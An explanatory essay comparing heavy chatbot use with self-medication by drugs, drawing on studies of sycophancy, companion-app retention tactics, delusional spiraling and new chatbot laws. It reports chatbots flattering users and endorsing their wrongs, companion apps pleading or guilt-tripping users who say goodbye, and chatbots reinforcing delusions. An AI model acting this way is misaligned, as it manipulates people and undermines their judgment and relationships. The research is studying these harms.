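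The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

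Khantzian's heroin users valued the drug because it quieted their anger. A chatbot that fuels anger may still serve as self-medication, because an angry person can find it a relief to hear that the anger is justified. This eases the person's doubt, but the anger stays the same or gets worse.

Human ratings give only limited support to the idea that people reward flattery and that training therefore produces flatterers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large collections of these ratings. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies in 36 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25 percent. In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim.

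The results also depended on who rated the replies. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Paid raters from five countries, in a project designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Asking people what they like therefore doesn't inevitably lead to sycophancy.

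Developers also use other AI models as judges, and harmless-sounding instructions to those judges can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee's team asked a model to write marking guides for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such guides and on 20 that favoured the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement averaged 40 percent with the first set and 37 percent with the second. The gap is small, particularly as the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it, but it appeared in all 20 pairs and was still growing when training stopped.

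Ratings from a single conversation also favour warmth too strongly. In Kirk's trial, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their initial advantage over the month, so a developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would like them later. Kirk's team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found newer ones more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderately warm version that participants became most attached to.

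### Replies to a goodbye

The company that runs a chatbot decides its purpose. If the company earns money from advertisements or subscriptions, it gains when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with six popular apps, said goodbye after four exchanges, and classified 200 replies from each app.

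| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some of the replies said that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at something worth staying for, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which had no advertisements or paid extras at the time.

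To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent between three and four more messages. Those who read the plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds.

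Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so the company may not benefit from them for long.

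These replies appeared after only four exchanges with a stranger, so they adapt more to the moment than to the person. The audit could not show whether anyone had designed them. A model trained on romantic fiction or rewarded for longer conversations might produce them without being instructed to. The opportunity for such replies is also limited in ordinary use, because people said goodbye in only 12 to 23 percent of the conversations the researchers examined, though more often in long ones.

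De Freitas later proposed that such pleas exploit the urge to look after others. A user who leaves would then give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need them. People who quit a drug don't face this second difficulty. The experiment gives the idea little support, because guilt did not explain why people stayed. But fifteen minutes is a short time to start feeling responsible for anyone, and De Freitas predicts a stronger effect in people who are already attached.

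### Relief now and distress later

In another invented example, a woman has quarrelled with her sister. A reply that takes her side lowers her distress by 3 points that night but leaves the quarrel unresolved. A reply that asks how her sister might have felt raises her distress by 1 point that night but lowers it by 4 the next week, once the two have made up. If she rates the replies that night, she will prefer the first, and training on her ratings will make the chatbot give more replies like it. Alcohol also makes the evening better and the next day worse, but its chemistry doesn't change in response to what drinkers enjoy.

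Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested part of this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often. In cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster about half the time.

In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought its replies were better and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In letters to the other person, half of the participants whose chatbot had endorsed their behaviour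 apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those whose chatbot had disapproved.

The study had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. It therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. It also measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't check whether participants later reconciled, felt better or went back to the chatbot, so the title's claim about "dependence" goes further than the experiments support.

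Kirk's trial lasted longer and measured how people felt. Participants assigned to emotional topics initially liked their conversations more than those assigned to politics did. Over the month, they came to rely on the AI more and ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by about a sixteenth of a standard deviation. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that discussing politics helped somewhat and that discussing feelings made no difference, despite its early appeal.

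If there is harm, it may not be visible in any single reply. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a long series of supportive replies can reinforce someone's withdrawal from other people, even though one such reply can be entirely appropriate.

### Beliefs that user and chatbot reinforce

Feelings often rest on beliefs. A man who is miserable because he thinks his colleagues despise him can get drunk without examining whether they do. If he tells a chatbot instead, its reply is likely to support the belief or question it, and his next message will build on that reply. Dohnány and colleagues compare the worst outcome to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased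 the other's. Because no human took part, the simulation is better evidence about the model than about people.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied 390,447 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Many of the delusions were that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had made a great discovery. The researchers used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how these endorsements affected later messages.

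Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. Over time, the chatbot's influence on itself mattered most, because once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted the data much better than one in which users influenced the chatbot but the chatbot did not influence users.

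The timing is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because a person who is becoming ill for other reasons might also write increasingly strange messages and receive increasingly strange replies. The labels were also imperfect, since about a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters. Because many participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, the study can't show how often this happens.

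*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a related analysis, reports that the chatbots in such conversations restated what the user had said, extended it, and added that it was unique or important. More than a third of their messages attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that even a perfectly rational user, who updates beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants, can become confident of something false. This happens more often as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic. Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts isn't enough to prevent it, since a chatbot could still mislead by mentioning only the true facts that suit the user. Warning users about sycophancy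 reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Delusional spiraling therefore isn't limited to people who are gullible or unwell, though irrationality presumably makes it more likely in practice.

### Chatbots that disagree

Adapting to the user can also help them. A chatbot can ask a lonely man about his sister and suggest that he call her, whereas alcohol has much the same effect on him whether or not she would be glad to hear from him. The chatbot can also question his belief about his colleagues, or direct him to help if he mentions suicide. A drug can make someone calm enough to apologise, but a chatbot can also point out that they were wrong. In Cheng's experiments, people apologised more when the chatbot disagreed with them.

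Current models differ enough to show that sycophancy isn't built into the technology. When the models in Bhattacharjee's test had no user profile, their rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 percent in the best to 48 percent in the worst. People may also accept a less flattering chatbot once they are used to it, since Kirk's participants came to like the cold versions more over the month.

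However, Cheng's participants were less inclined to return to the chatbot that disapproved of them, and a chatbot can't help people who have stopped using it. The users who most need a second opinion may also be the quickest to tell the chatbot to stop giving one, or to switch to another chatbot that agrees with them.

### Are drugs really fixed?

Drug users do a good deal to adjust a drug's effects themselves. They can get different effects from alcohol by drinking more or less. The setting matters too, since drinking in a pub offers company that may be missing at home. A fuller formula would be relief = f(drug, dose, setting, state). In the worked example, if heavy drinking relieved anger as well as heroin did, some of the angry people would choose alcohol, and specificity would weaken even without a chatbot.

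This objection is right that a drug's effects vary. But the drinker has to adjust them, usually by trial and error, and can choose only among alcohol's effects. A chatbot can adapt its reply even when the user doesn't know what to ask for. This is a difference of degree, and it is smaller when users write detailed instructions for their chatbots or when a drinker has years of practice.

Expectation also changes a drug's effects, which is why alcohol researchers use placebos. But expectation is part of the person's state, which the formula already includes, and it affects how people respond to chatbots too. Cheng's team told some participants that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Participants thought better of the reply when told it came from a human, but sycophancy swayed their judgement just as much in both cases.

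Tolerance makes the contrast between alcohol and chatbots harder to draw, because past drinking also changes how alcohol affects someone. But tolerance changes only the drinker, while a year of conversations with a chatbot may change both the user and the replies. Distillers and drug dealers do alter their products to suit their customers, but they do so slowly and can't make a different product for each customer every evening.

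### A friend or a therapist

Friends also adapt to people. They remember last week's crisis, learn which jokes to avoid, and sometimes say what the other person wants to hear, so a chatbot may be more like a relationship than a drug. Researchers disagree about whether to call a person's bond with a chatbot a relationship. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, some compare it to the one-sided intimacy people feel with celebrities, while others object that a celebrity doesn't answer or remember, and see the bond as similar to a relationship but not an ordinary friendship.

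The comparison explains things the drug comparison can't, such as why people say goodbye to a chatbot and why they mourn a particular model when another would answer the same questions. It also makes sycophancy seem less unusual. Cheng's participants were equally swayed by flattery they attributed to a human, so a flattering friend could presumably do the same damage. The chatbot differs in that it flatters more often and is always available.

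Unlike a chatbot, most friends get tired, have troubles of their own, and hear other versions of the story, which limits how far they adapt to a person. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots abandon a position too readily when challenged and may fail to object when a user oversteps a boundary. A therapist adapts more deliberately, and sometimes against the patient's wishes. Khantzian's gruffness with one patient led to a useful exchange, but if the patient had given him a thumbs-down that evening, the rating would have counted against the gruffness.

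In an experiment De Freitas describes, texting a companion chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person. The human partners may have had an advantage because they had met the participants briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. But if adapting to the user were all that mattered, a highly supportive chatbot should have done better than a stranger with no special skill. De Freitas suggests that a human peer may offer something else, such as an introduction to other people.

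## Helping people who rely heavily on a drug or a chatbot

Khantzian liked to begin treatment by asking "What did the drug do for you?" His patients had usually heard plenty about the harm it was doing. In his Psychiatric Times article, he wrote that dire warnings from relatives and clinicians mostly don't help, because they add to the shame and guilt that addicted people already feel. If a man drinks partly to escape shame, a lecture about his liver gives him another reason to drink, and he will probably tell the person lecturing him as little as possible.

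Khantzian was willing to discuss danger, and he was frank with his methadone patients about his distaste for injecting. But he first wanted to understand why a drug appealed to a patient, so that the two of them could look for something else that would serve the same purpose.

A counsellor could likewise ask a heavy chatbot user what the chatbot does for them. Suppose a divorced woman talks to a companion chatbot until two every morning. When asked, she says that she keeps going over the same arguments with her ex-husband, and that the chatbot is the only listener that doesn't sigh. She has a sister and friends, but she is afraid of wearing them out. A divorce support group might help, because people there expect to hear the same story more than once, and she would listen to theirs in return. A counsellor who had simply assumed she needed company might have suggested a choir, which wouldn't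 address her problem. If she had said that the house was too quiet at night, a choir or a lodger would have been a better idea.

Her answer could be mistaken, since people are often wrong about why they do things. In the diary studies of alcohol, people who said they drank to cope did not drink more on bad days. The counsellor should treat her answer as a guess and test it by seeing whether she still stays up until two once she has somewhere else to repeat herself.

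### Does treating distress reduce drug use?

If people take drugs to relieve distress, relieving it some other way should reduce their drug use. Researchers have tested this mainly in people who have both an addiction and depression. In 2004, the psychiatrists Edward Nunes and Frances Levin combined 14 trials that compared antidepressants with a placebo in 848 patients dependent on alcohol, opiates or cocaine. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research unit, judged their analysis well conducted.

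The first row of the table gives Nunes and Levin's results. The second is from *Clinical interventions for adults with comorbid alcohol use and depressive disorders* (Grant, Azhar and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of 36 trials with 2,729 participants. The other rows are from *Effectiveness of Psychosocial Interventions for Adults With Substance Use Disorder* (Simpson, Essat and colleagues, 2025), a summary of 28 earlier reviews. The figures are effect sizes, and higher ones favour the treatment.

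| Treatment | Compared with | Effect on depression or trauma symptoms | Effect on substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Placebo | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for people with depression and an alcohol disorder | No additional treatment | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Psychological treatment for depression, the addiction or both | Usual care, a waiting list or another inactive comparison | 0.25 | 0.25 |
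| Trauma-focused therapy for people with post-traumatic stress disorder and an addiction | Usual psychotherapy | 0.43 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Antidepressants improved mood somewhat and reduced drug use slightly. Trials with larger improvements in depression also tended to have larger reductions in how much people used, as Khantzian would have expected. But few patients stayed abstinent, and Nunes and Levin concluded that the addiction needed treatment too. The antidepressants may also have been too weak to test Khantzian's claim properly. Six of the 14 trials found no benefit for depression, and a later analysis, *Pharmacological Treatment of Mood Disorders and Comorbid Addictions*, reported an effect size of only 0.16 for medication on depression.

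The results for therapy are harder to reconcile with the claim. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, had about twice the effect of antidepressants on depression but no more effect on substance use. Comparisons between reviews are rough because the patients and control groups differ. Grant and colleagues also had low confidence in the figure for alcohol use, and very low confidence in every estimate of full recovery from either condition.

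Trauma-focused therapy relieved trauma symptoms more than ordinary therapy did, but there was no detectable difference in substance use between the two groups afterwards. Both groups may still have used less than before, since people in the comparison groups of such trials often improve too.

Treating only depression tests the claim more directly, because any fall in drug use is then more likely to come from improved mood. *Review of Studies Regarding Assessment of Families Where Children Are at Risk* describes an analysis by Hides and colleagues of interpersonal therapy, which treats depression by working on relationships. It relieved depression more than brief supportive therapy did, but the advantage was gone three months later. Neither therapy reduced substance use.

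The cause of the depression may also matter. *Efficacy of pharmacotherapeutics for patients comorbid with alcohol use disorders* cites an analysis by Foulds and colleagues in which antidepressants had a significant effect only in trials of people whose depression was independent of their drinking. Someone who is depressed because of drinking may need help with the drinking first. In *Exploring the relationship between proactive e-alcohol therapy and symptoms of anxiety*, the number of people with moderate to severe anxiety or depression halved within three months of treatment for alcohol problems. But everyone in that trial received some form of care, and some would probably have felt better without it.

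Treating both conditions together seems wiser than choosing between them. Simpson and colleagues concluded that coordinated treatment was better than treating one condition alone, although in one of their reviews the advantage was in mental health, not substance use. In another review, trauma-focused therapy combined with medication for the addiction had large effects on trauma symptoms (0.92) and drinking (1.10). The medication may explain much of the effect on drinking.

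So the treatment claim is partly right. Relieving distress makes people feel better and probably reduces their drug use a little, but it seldom ends an addiction. Lembke's warning that doctors may neglect the addiction itself looks justified. Khantzian could reply that people come to take a drug for its own sake over time, but in that case treating the original distress would work best early on, before most patients reach a psychiatrist.

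### Limiting time and access

A time limit on chatbot use takes away some of the relief without reducing the distress. If Khantzian is right, people are then likely to look for a substitute, as Wurmser's patients did when they lost their supply of narcotics. A lonely teenager who reaches the limit on one chatbot might open another, start drinking, or phone a friend. A company that measured only the time spent on its own app would count all three as successes.

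American states began with reminders rather than limits. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to *SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the law requires companion-chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors that they are talking to AI and should take breaks. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes SB 243 as the first comprehensive state law of its kind, and notes that Washington and Oregon have since begun to regulate how chatbots keep people engaged.

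About a dozen states had companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that most require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to AI, though some states require this only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. A three-hour reminder will do little for someone who opens the app for ten minutes at a time, especially if the count restarts with each session. Many people who are attached to a chatbot also already know that it is artificial.

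California went much further in September 2026 with SB 1119, also called "Adam's Law". As Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, explains, the name refers to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, replaces SB 243's specific duties towards minors with a longer list. From July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must have these default settings for them:

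- no more than one hour in a single session;
- no more than two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no memory carried from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16.

Only a parent can change these settings. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everybody, so some adults could face the limits too.

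The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI and MIT found the heaviest ChatGPT users fared worst on average. This may be a reason to limit use, but limits would not make those people happier if they used ChatGPT more because they were already unhappy. A trial would have to assign some heavy users to a limit and check how they felt, what else they did with the time, and whether they moved to another app.

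Time may also be the wrong thing to limit. In the one-year study by Suh and colleagues, using AI to manage feelings and difficulties was more closely tied to later problems than frequent use was. A two-hour limit would stop a boy who spends Saturday afternoon on a role-played adventure, but not a girl who spends twenty minutes a night telling a chatbot what she tells nobody else. Suh and colleagues point out that companies could infer the purpose of use from their logs. That would let a company respond to the girl, but it would also mean monitoring her most private conversations.

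Stricter limits carry a greater risk of leaving someone without support. In 2025, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* quotes his veto message, in which he said he wanted to protect children without an approach that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". Users were distressed when companies altered or withdrew their companion chatbots, which suggests that a sudden ban could hurt the people most attached to them. But a limit alone doesn't change the chatbot's replies. An analysis of SB 243 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions a case in which a companion chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager to harm a parent who had tried to limit the teenager's use of it.

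### Changing the replies

A company can also train its chatbot to direct users towards other people. Under Khantzian's hypothesis, users should come to need the chatbot less if it still brings them relief while leading them to other sources of it. If the retrained chatbot brings less relief and offers nothing in its place, users should move to one that comforts them more.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an attempt to help people who rely heavily on a chatbot. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It trained an updated GPT-5 to encourage contact with other people, and made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for future models.

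OpenAI estimates that, after an update, replies that fell short of its own standard on emotional reliance became about 80 percent less common in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met the standard 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the August version of GPT-5. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Across the sensitive topics OpenAI tested, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good 71 to 77 percent of the time.

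OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credited the August version with "meaningful improvements" over its predecessor in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That claim is compatible with the model failing half the cases in the later test, because those cases were unusually hard.

These figures describe only the replies, so they can't show whether anyone felt less lonely, slept more or rang a friend. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues did measure effects on people, and it suggests that a company can affect attachment by changing a model's manner. But the colder versions it tested were not designed to direct anyone towards friends.

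One of OpenAI's sample replies closely resembles Khantzian's approach. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better. Khantzian would probably have approved of the question. However, a therapist can spend months helping a patient act on the answer, and can notice when the patient avoids answering. A chatbot's question also encourages the user to keep chatting with it.

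OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to a different, safer model. This could protect someone in a crisis, but a person attached to one particular model could feel they had lost a confidant while sharing something personal.

Recent laws regulate what chatbots say as well as how long people spend with them. Oregon's law, as Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it, bars companion chatbots from simulating emotional dependence on a minor. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, praising children excessively, or discouraging breaks. These rules would cover many of the messages that companion apps use to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. They don't forbid a chatbot to comfort a child, but companies may find it difficult to distinguish comforting children from encouraging them to rely on the chatbot,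 since a child who feels better after a conversation is likely to come back.

SB 1119 could also make some children less willing to confide in a chatbot. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must also tell children with linked accounts that a parent may learn of such risks. The rule could save lives, but some teenagers who chose a chatbot because nobody would find out may stop mentioning suicide or self-harm.

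### Treating the distress behind chatbot use

If people rely on chatbots because they are lonely, treating their loneliness should reduce their reliance. Folk and Dunn's surveys provide some evidence for this, since loneliness predicted more social use of chatbots four months later. But Suh and colleagues found that neither loneliness nor mental health at the start of their study reliably predicted problematic use. Age was the only personal characteristic they examined that did. Their small study could have missed a modest effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that treating loneliness would prevent most problematic use.

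The drug trials suggest that such treatment would improve people's mood more than it reduced their chatbot use. The reduction might be larger than it was with drugs, because chatbots cause no chemical withdrawal that would keep people using them once the original distress has lifted. Reducing use also matters less with chatbots. Drinking a bottle of vodka a day is dangerous even for someone who is no longer lonely, but chatting for half an hour each evening may not be a problem.

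Treating only the distress can leave a habit or a harmful design in place. The divorced woman's counsellor could spend months on her fear of being a burden while the app sent her a notification every night at eleven and showed messages begging her to stay whenever she said goodbye. Turning off the notifications takes a minute, and she could switch to a chatbot that doesn't pressure her to stay. But deleting the app in the first week would take away her only patient listener before she had found another.

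Methadone clinics face a similar choice, and they keep giving patients a safer opiate while they work on the rest of their lives. By the same reasoning, the woman could keep using the chatbot while she tries the support group, and start going to bed earlier once she has told her story there a few times. If the group doesn't help, she and the counsellor will need to ask again what the chatbot does for her.
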